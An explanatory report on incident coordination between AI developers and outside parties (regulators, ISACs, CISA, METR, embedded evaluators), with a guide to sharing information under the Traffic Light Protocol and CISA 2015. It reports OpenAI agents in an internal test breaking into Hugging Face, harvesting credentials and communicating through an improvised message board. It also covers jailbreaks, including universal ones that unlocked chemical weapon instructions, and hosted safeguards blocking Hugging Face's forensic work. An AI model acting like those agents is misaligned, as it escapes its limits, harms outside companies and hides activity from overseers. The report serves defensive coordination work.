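# How AI companies coordinate with safety organisations and industry security groups during incidents

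## What coordination means when an AI system fails or is attacked

Incident coordination is the work an AI company does with outsiders when someone attacks or misuses one of its models, when someone finds a weakness in a model's safeguards, or when a model does something nobody asked it to do. Most of the practice and much of its vocabulary come from cybersecurity. Coordination matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier developer has the model, the records of what it did and the staff who understand it. But it cannot access the servers of a company its model has damaged, repair another firm's software or inspect a rival's model for the same weakness, so it needs outside help, often urgently.

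### Four kinds of event

The most familiar kind of incident is an attack on a model or its developer, which may come through someone else's product. On 31 March 2026, intruders compromised Axios, a tool that many software developers use, and the attack affected OpenAI. NE Herald reported that OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or its internal systems, but that it tightened the process that certifies its Mac apps as genuine.

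A customer can misuse an AI model without breaking into any systems. The terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking, which means writing inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The members want help with weapons and with planning attacks (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026).

Sometimes people discover a flaw in a model's safeguards before anyone has used it to cause harm. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic knew of no resulting harm, but on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched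 both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls eighteen days later.

Finally, a model may act outside its limits without a human attacker. During an internal test in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

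These kinds of incident overlap, and responders may not know at first which kind they have. Hugging Face saw the July intrusion as an attack. It contained the intruder and went to the police without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The outside parties

Most outside organisations can only help, warn or advise an AI company, but a regulator can compel it to act. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Fable's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers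 found both extraordinarily strong.

An independent evaluator can publish its own findings. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to check the findings in OpenAI's own report. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research also investigated. They published separately, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

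A cyber agency is mainly useful for connecting people. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) issued a playbook of voluntary procedures that companies, federal agencies and foreign partners can use to share information about threats to AI systems.

| Outside party | Example | What it can do that the developer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Affected company | Hugging Face | Search its own systems, remove an intruder, replace its own passwords and warn its own customers |
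| Software vendor | JFrog, which makes a tool that OpenAI's agents exploited | Repair the product for everyone who uses it |
| Rival developer | Google DeepMind, from Anthropic's point of view | Test its own models for the same flaw and look for the same abuser among its own accounts |
| ISAC (information sharing and analysis center) | The membership body through which an industry exchanges security warnings | Combine reports from many companies and pass them on without exposing the source |
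| Cyber agency | CISA | Bring in other agencies, other industries and foreign governments |
| Regulator | US Department of Commerce | Force a company to act, up to withdrawing a model |
| Government AI institute | CAISI; the UK AI Security Institute | Test a model or its safeguards and give officials a technical opinion from outside the company |
| Independent evaluator | METR | Investigate and publish conclusions that the developer did not write |

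### Sharing, reporting and responding

A developer can call all of these parties and still do the job badly, because it may want quite different things from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to sort this out in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). People often use the three terms in that title interchangeably. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it. The Forum separates them along four lines:

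| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
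| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive the reports | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

Sharing depends on trust. The Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear that being candid will expose them to penalties or lawsuits, or help a competitor. Reporting, by contrast, is generally a legal duty, as it now is for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois, so what gets reported depends largely on where the law sets the threshold. Many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, will fall below it. The Forum would leave those cases to voluntary channels, since a duty to report every worrying sign could discourage companies from volunteering any.

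The Frontier Model Forum's member companies have to file such reports, so its preference for narrow definitions and longer deadlines warrants some caution. The Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, that it is not involved in mandatory reporting itself. The distinction is useful whatever one thinks of the Forum's preferences, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose that on a Monday morning a developer's monitoring detects a customer who has jailbroken its model and is using it to look for weak points in a hospital group's network. The developer starts with incident response by closing the account, adjusting its filters and calling the hospital group with the details its staff need to search their own systems, including the times, the network addresses and the model's answers. By the afternoon, the staff have found an intruder on one server and removed the intruder's access.

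The developer shares information with its rivals about how to recognise the jailbreak and what the account looked like, because a customer expelled by one company may well sign up with another. The rivals do not need the hospital's name. Meanwhile, the developer's lawyers check whether the event meets the legal criteria for incident reporting. If it does, the company notifies the authority within the legal deadline and corrects the notice as it learns more from the investigation.

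Confusing the three leads to four mistakes. If the company treats the legal notice as its response, the notice goes out on time but the hospital hears nothing, because the official who opens it may have neither the staff nor the duty to call. If telling rivals automatically counts as admitting a reportable incident, the lawyers will hold back the warning until they are certain, and by then the customer will have a new account elsewhere. If the authority wants a full explanation of the cause by Tuesday, it will get a guess. If every failed jailbreak requires a formal notice, the hospital case will be one of thousands. The Forum warns against all four mistakes in general terms.

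The Fable 5 affair gives developers a reason to worry about disclosing flaws. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly given the Trump administration a report on the jailbreak before the Commerce Department issued its order, which applied to Anthropic and not to Amazon. Even so, developers deciding whether to tell outsiders about their own flaws have seen how quickly such knowledge can lead to an order to withdraw a product.

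### Where ISACs came from

Other industries faced the same reluctance in the 1990s. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on critical infrastructure, meaning the power, banking, telecommunications, water, transport and emergency systems a country cannot do without. The government wanted to learn of attacks on these systems, preferably through voluntary reports from their owners and operators. In a white paper explaining the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) promised to encourage industry to create an "information sharing and analysis center", or ISAC.

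The centre would gather reports from companies, analyse them, remove sensitive details and send the results to industry and to an enlarged warning centre at the FBI. It would also pass FBI warnings back to companies. Industry would decide on the centre's design, but the intended model was something like the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, with strong technical staff, a store of statistics and no role in regulation or law enforcement. Companies would stay free to talk to the government directly. The white paper also ordered studies of the obstacles, including legal liability, trade secrets and the risk that a warning might reach someone who would misuse it. AI developers now argue about much the same obstacles.

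The white paper described a single center, but industries formed separate ones for their own sectors. In February 2001 the Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises the US Congress, still listed the private sector's "ability and willingness" to share information with the government as an open issue. IT-ISAC, the center for information technology companies, admits in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that people used to regard ISACs as ineffective. It says they have since proved their worth, but as an ISAC it has an interest in saying so.

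AI developers have adopted the model of a voluntary group with no regulatory powers. The Forum names aviation and nuclear energy as the industries to learn from, but the agreement its members signed in March 2025 looks much like an ISAC. Companies join by choice, exchange warnings with their peers and may use what they learn only for safety and security. The agreement is much narrower than an ISAC, though, with six companies in its first phase, and it covers only the gravest risks.

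A government-backed ISAC for AI has been slower to appear. The White House called for one in July 2025, but the following February a CISA official knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). AI also lacks official status as a critical infrastructure sector, which the older centers developed around. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a new report that was still urging the US government to grant that status.

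### Why AI incidents strain the model

A security warning is easiest to use when it includes a specific instruction, such as to block an address or install an update. A warning about a flaw in an AI model often can't include one. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, have pointed out that models' flaws are harder to pin down than ordinary bugs because models learn their behaviour from data rather than following a programmer's logic. Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model proof against all jailbreaks.

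People disagree about how much this matters. Google has argued that jailbreaks do not suit disclosure programmes because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable repair partly supports them, since Anthropic blocked one narrow technique in under three weeks. But the government was waiting and Anthropic's newest models were switched off, and few reports will get that much attention.

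Organisations can struggle to agree on how serious a flaw is. Anthropic described the Amazon technique as a borderline case that gave access to routine defensive work, while RANE reported a jailbreak that threatened national security. Software flaws have a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but in June 2026 jailbreaks had no equivalent for either side to cite.

A software flaw also has an obvious owner. When OpenAI found a flaw in a JFrog product on OpenAI's servers, it told JFrog, which could repair it. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, in which case telling only one developer leaves the others exposed, and telling the public gives the method to anyone who wants to use it. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) classed universal jailbreaks, which open up a wide range of harmful requests at once, as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. Research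 by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

After the Amazon report, Anthropic tested rival models and found that several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable had. Anthropic had already said that other public models needed no jailbreak to do so. The tests therefore help show how much the flaw let people do that they couldn't already do with other models, but they don't show whether the same trick would defeat a rival's safeguards.

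It can also be unclear which team inside the company is responsible. Security teams traditionally deal with break-ins and stolen data, and safety teams with how a model behaves, so a jailbreak or a misbehaving agent can belong to both or to neither. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI sends people to a safety mailbox instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Smaller firms do little better. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked at 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and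 only 18% explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI.

The same gap can occur within a single company. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled a security incident on the same system in early July did not understand that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. Their staff repaired the system and the tests resumed on 7 July. Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

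## Setting up contacts before an incident

Two of the main AI incidents of summer 2026 began around a weekend. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents moved through its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Reaching the right person outside the company takes more preparation. A company needs named contacts, a channel that still works after a break-in, signed confidentiality terms, authority to share information without a new legal review, and a schedule for testing all of these.

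### What to have ready

A company should have the name and phone number of one person and at least one deputy at every outside party it may have to call, and it should give out the same details for its own staff. The deputy is needed when the main contact can't be reached, for example during a flight. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute, as Barton-Cooper found with SpaceXAI's.

A developer's contact list has to name people at each safety organisation who already know about the project. METR (2026), for example, sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. A developer that calls METR's general number may reach someone who has never heard of the project.

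A backup channel matters because an intruder inside a company's network may be reading its email and chat, or the company may have to shut both down to get the intruder out. OpenAI's agents collected credentials at Hugging Face and got into several internal clusters of machines. Hugging Face did not report any intrusion into its email, but in the first hours of such an incident nobody can be sure that email is safe. A company with no other channel must then either risk informing the intruder or stop talking to the people who could help. The backup can be as simple as phone numbers on paper and a messaging group whose accounts do not depend on the company's login system. Each side also needs a way to check that a caller is genuine, since faking an emergency is a good way to extract secrets.

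The outside party also needs a backup, because it can be attacked too. METR, for example, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

If the two sides have not signed confidentiality terms before an incident, their lawyers will be negotiating them while the intruder is still active. Badly drafted terms can also stop partners from warning others. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws in software. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and smaller banks depended on it to hear about flaws in software they also used. It could not formally tell them until Anthropic changed the confidentiality agreement in May 2026, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees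 Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, told the paper that no one should be "contractually restricted from warning others". An exception for such warnings is easier to write into the agreement at the start.

Even with good terms, someone must be authorised to use them at any hour. Lawyers can agree in advance which kinds of message a duty officer may send alone and which must wait. Otherwise every warning needs legal review and goes out only as quickly as the most cautious reviewer allows. The officer also has to understand what the technical staff are describing, which OpenAI's leaders did not in early July 2026.

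Contact arrangements go out of date as people change jobs, numbers lapse and encryption keys expire, usually without anyone noticing until they are needed. A workable schedule might be to call every number each quarter, send a test message over the backup channel, and rehearse an invented incident with the outside parties once or twice a year. The monitoring that detects incidents also needs testing, because a contact list is no use if nobody knows an incident is happening. In autumn 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and had found a number of new weaknesses.

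### The CISA exercises

The US cyber agency CISA has rehearsed AI incidents in two joint tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident without touching real systems. CISA organised them through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings companies and government agencies together to plan for cyberattacks.

The first exercise took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts from government and industry attended, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA Hosts AI Cybersecurity Exercise* (2024), which names Microsoft, OpenAI and the security company Palo Alto Networks among the firms involved. In the second, CISA had AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their operations try out a draft of its collaboration playbook. The series also had international participants.

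CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the simulated event only as a multistage incident involving a system that uses AI. Participants went through their response procedures, looked for weak points in company and government plans, and worked out what information they would want from one another. The main product of the exercises was the 2025 playbook.

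It is hard to tell whether the exercises helped anyone respond faster, because CISA's summary gives their aims but not results such as how long one participant took to reach another. OpenAI attended the first exercise, but two years later its security team made contact with Hugging Face's only after Hugging Face had started containing the intrusion alone. That is hardly a fair test of the exercises, since Hugging Face did not know whose agents it was dealing with. A third exercise could simulate this situation, in which the AI developer is the source of the attack and the victim does not know whom to call.

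### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

A rehearsal can also show whether the responders' tools work. Hugging Face learned during a real incident that it could not use the AI models it tried first.

Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. They needed to put the events in order, find out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They also wanted indicators of compromise, the technical traces that show an intruder was present. This work would usually have taken days, so they gave it to their own AI agents.

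Hugging Face's staff first tried frontier models hosted by commercial providers. The analysis required sending those models large amounts of the intruder's actual commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It did not name the providers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and installed it on the company's own machines. The analysis then took hours. Running the model in-house also kept the live credentials in the log from leaving the company.

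Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The test was meant to measure the most the models could do, so OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses in its public products. The intruder therefore ran without the commercial-model safeguards that had delayed Hugging Face.

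Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before an incident. It said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared that experience with the providers. This is only one case, and the company did not say how much time it lost. But the cause was general, since any team that investigates an AI-driven intrusion will have to show a model a lot of real attack material.

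### Trusted access or a model of one's own

Providers address this by vetting defenders in advance through trusted-access programmes. A provider verifies a security team's identity, then lets it use certain models with looser safeguards. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the intrusion and urged other defenders to apply.

Earlier membership might not have solved the problem. PromptArmor, a security company, pointed out that such programmes often cover only some of a provider's models, so the newest ones keep their full safeguards even for members. In July 2026 Anthropic's programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, then its latest release.

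Depending on a hosted model in an emergency has other risks. The model can become unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June. A security team using it in the middle of an investigation would have had to start again with something else. The provider may also be involved in the incident. If Hugging Face had already belonged to OpenAI's programme, it might have uploaded the attack log, including credentials, to the company whose agents had produced it. That might have helped if someone at OpenAI had recognised the pattern, but a victim would presumably want to know the provider was involved before deciding whether to share the log.

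A self-hosted model avoids these problems, but someone has to buy or rent the machines, install the model, and keep it up to date. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best commercial ones. Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise because hosting models is its business. One reader commented under the disclosure that smaller firms might be left "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's desktop AI computers, but that claim is worth checking before anyone relies on it.

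The case for a self-hosted model is stronger when analysing logs full of stolen credentials, because it worked at Hugging Face and nobody outside the company using it can turn it off. It still makes sense to apply for trusted access, which is more useful before and after that analysis. Finding and fixing a company's own weak points, for example, benefits from the strongest model and involves less dangerous data. A firm too small to run its own model could ask whether its forensic contractor has one. Whichever option a company chooses, it can test the system beforehand on the log of an old attack to see if it completes the analysis.

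### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing a safety organisation has to a standing contact at an AI developer is a desk in the developer's office. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began offering desks to embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company under agreed terms.

The Hugging Face intrusion strengthened the case for embedded evaluators. Outside testers had usually examined a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, had a stake in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the timing supports the argument. METR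 published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before that model helped break into Hugging Face during an internal test.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Part of their role would be to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and to "report incidents", according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-level access too.

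Anthropic's arrangement began in October with six METR employees. They have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require redactions. Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. In October it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

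OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets them publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to wait. It had signalled the second condition in September, when it listed time to fix findings before publication among its principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The terms differ a good deal from one assessor to another:

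| Assessor and host | Scope | Publication and redaction | Bearing on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes without a veto; it can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on it | Amodei's pledge includes reporting incidents |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their controls | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Looks for attempts during internal use |
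| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); a second study of monitoring is planned | OpenAI's general terms | Looks for misbehaviour that existing monitors missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information | Testing only |
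| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Publishes lessons as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Testing and debugging |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to its deal with OpenAI. One limit is that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

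Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as restricted and "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. They intend to broaden access after the pilot, in early 2027.

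Many safety researchers were disappointed and said OpenAI's programme fell far short of its promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

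Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they have already limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Research methods are close to Anthropic's commercial secrets, so the company might redact less from a report on an incident, though perhaps not if the incident happened during training.

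Gyges objects to the arrangement more fundamentally, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR secured about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, partly to investigate incidents. More funding does not resolve Gyges's strongest objection, which is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

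### Government institutes and pre-release access

Government institutes began this work before the embedded assessors did. In August 2024 the US institute now called CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, that the US and UK institutes had helped to test its o3 model. OpenAI had given its outside testers early versions as well as the launch candidates. It said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in its own system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI therefore has considerable control over what the public learns through them.

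These relationships are mainly for testing, but they can also help during an incident. In the Fable 5 affair of June 2026, for example, a developer that had never worked with CAISI would have had to start with introductions and paperwork.

The same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw models and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November.

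A framework tied to release dates would have missed part of the July intrusion. According to OpenAI, the more capable of the models involved was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so no 30-day period would have started. Transluce's terms have a similar gap. Its staff may examine at least one internal-only model, but if they found that such a model had broken into another company, they could tell OpenAI and the board's committee but could not publish the finding.

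In the first hours of an incident, an evaluator who sees an agent entering someone else's servers needs permission to alert a named person at the developer, and to call the victim if that person does not act. A right to publish a report months later, even an unredacted one, does not provide that permission. Amodei's phrase "report incidents" could cover such a call, depending on whom evaluators may report to and how soon. The agreement should settle both points before an incident.

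## Deciding what may be shared and with whom

Someone with permission to call an outside party in an emergency still has to decide what to say. That depends on who can act on the information, what harm would follow if it leaked, and what the law and the company's contracts allow. Considering each detail separately helps, because the answers can differ within a single report.

The hospital group in the earlier example can search its servers for a network address but has no use for the jailbreak's wording, which a rival AI developer needs.

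The damage from a leak varies just as much. If a network address leaks, the intruder may realise that someone has noticed and move elsewhere. If a victim's name leaks, the victim may face lawsuits or a second attacker. A leaked method for defeating a safeguard is worse, because strangers can use it until every affected developer has a fix. Withholding information also does harm, which a company can easily overlook because it falls on outsiders.

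It makes sense to bring in lawyers once the company knows what it wants to send. A lawyer asked to release a 200-page investigation file will probably refuse, but may quickly approve sending four facts to two named recipients. The lawyer has to check contracts as well as statutes, as JPMorganChase's trouble warning smaller banks showed.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

A company also has to tell recipients how far they may pass the information on. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter form:

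| Label | Who may have the information | When a source may use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, only those present | Nobody can act on the information effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, when the source wants to keep the information inside that organisation |
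| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and among its clients who need to know | Recipients need support to act effectively, but sharing beyond the organisations involved would put privacy, reputation or operations at risk |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the recipient's community, but not through public channels | The information would raise awareness in the wider community |
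| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright | The information carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

Some of these words have special meanings. "Clients" are those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, so a company that only pays for a chatbot is not a client. An "organisation" can be as broad as the whole membership of an information-sharing body, so a warning sent to an ISAC may reach more people than the sender expects. If the source of a GREEN message does not define the "community", recipients should assume it means the cybersecurity and defence community, which includes many security staff but could exclude AI safety researchers.

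The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) has no penalties, so a source that wants a remedy when someone ignores a label needs a signed confidentiality agreement. FIRST, which maintains TLP, states that the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and does not cover licensing, encryption or other rules for handling information. FIRST also does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws, so marking an email to a government agency RED does not stop a journalist from requesting it. The source has to make sure that recipients understand the labels, and recipients need its explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows. The source can also add its own restrictions. For example, an AI developer might forbid recipients to paste a message into a hosted AI model.

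### One jailbreak, four versions

Suppose a developer's testers find a jailbreak that defeats the biological safeguards on its own model, and the same input works on two rivals' models. Nobody appears to have used it to cause harm. The developer could prepare four versions of what it knows:

| Recipient | What it gets | What the developer removes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | The input, the kind of biological request it unlocks, and whether it worked on that rival's model | The models' answers, the other rival's results, customer data and anything about unreleased products | AMBER+STRICT |
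| Government institute, such as CAISI | The input, the results for all three models, and access to the developer's unrepaired model | Saved copies of the answers, and customer data | RED, for named specialists |
| Customers | Notice that the safeguards are changing, which harmless biology requests the change may block, and a contact | The input, the technique and the rivals' names | CLEAR |
| The public, after the repair | What failed and when, how serious it was, and what the developer changed | The input, the technique, the answers and anything that would help someone reconstruct them | CLEAR |

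The rivals need the input itself because they can't test a repair without it. A RED label would confine it to the people who opened the message, and they would have to ask permission before showing it to the colleagues who train the filters. AMBER+STRICT would let them share it with those colleagues without asking. The rivals don't need the models' answers, which are the most dangerous part, because they can see from a pass or fail result whether they have a problem.

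The institute, by contrast, has to judge whether the answers would really help someone make a weapon. For that, its biologists need to see some answers, but they can generate them on the unrepaired model, so nobody has to send them a file of weapons advice. The rivals should hear about the flaw no later than the institute does, in case the government reacts as it did to the Fable 5 report.

A notice to thousands of customers will leak, so the developer should write it as a public document. The developer can call any customers who need more detail, such as a vaccine maker that uses the model with looser biological safeguards.

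The public version comes out only after the developers have repaired their models or an agreed time has passed. If one of the models is open-weight, its maker cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the method may have to stay secret indefinitely.

Before the company releases any of the four versions, one person should read them all side by side. The customers' notice shows which requests the new filter blocks, and the public account describes the kind of failure. Each may be harmless alone, but together they could help someone work out the technique.

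### What the 2015 Act covers

The main US law on this kind of sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA. It protects companies only when they voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures".

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

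- malicious probing of a system;
- a security vulnerability, or a way to exploit one;
- a method of defeating a security control;
- a method of getting a legitimate user to help an intruder unwittingly;
- an intruder's means of controlling a system remotely;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it.

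A defensive measure is a technique, device, signature or other step that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability in an information system. The term excludes measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent.

The definitions of the terms in that list narrow it considerably. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. An action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service does not count. The company's purpose in sharing must also be to protect an information system or its data. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) confirms that the Act protects information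 about AI only if it meets these definitions.

A stolen credential is the easiest case. For example, a developer might learn that an intruder has taken a cloud company's access key. The key's identifier, the time of the theft and the addresses that used the key are indicators because they describe the incident. The secret key itself may not be an indicator, since the owner can usually recognise it without seeing it in full.

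Whether a jailbreak prompt fits the definition depends on what the prompt unlocks. A prompt that gets a model to attack a hospital's network fits well because it helps to describe a threat to that network. So does one that makes an AI agent leak a user's files, because it defeats a control that protects confidentiality. The biological jailbreak fits badly because the safeguard it defeats protects people from a weapon, not a computer system from intrusion. A lawyer could argue that getting past the filter harms the integrity of the model as an information system, but a company that relied on that argument would be taking a risk.

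CISA's playbook leaves doubt about what companies may share. Its checklist asks them to include the adversarial prompt and the response showing that the prompt worked. But the playbook does not cover risks to human life or health, and it directs unpublished demonstrations of a flaw to a separate reporting form.

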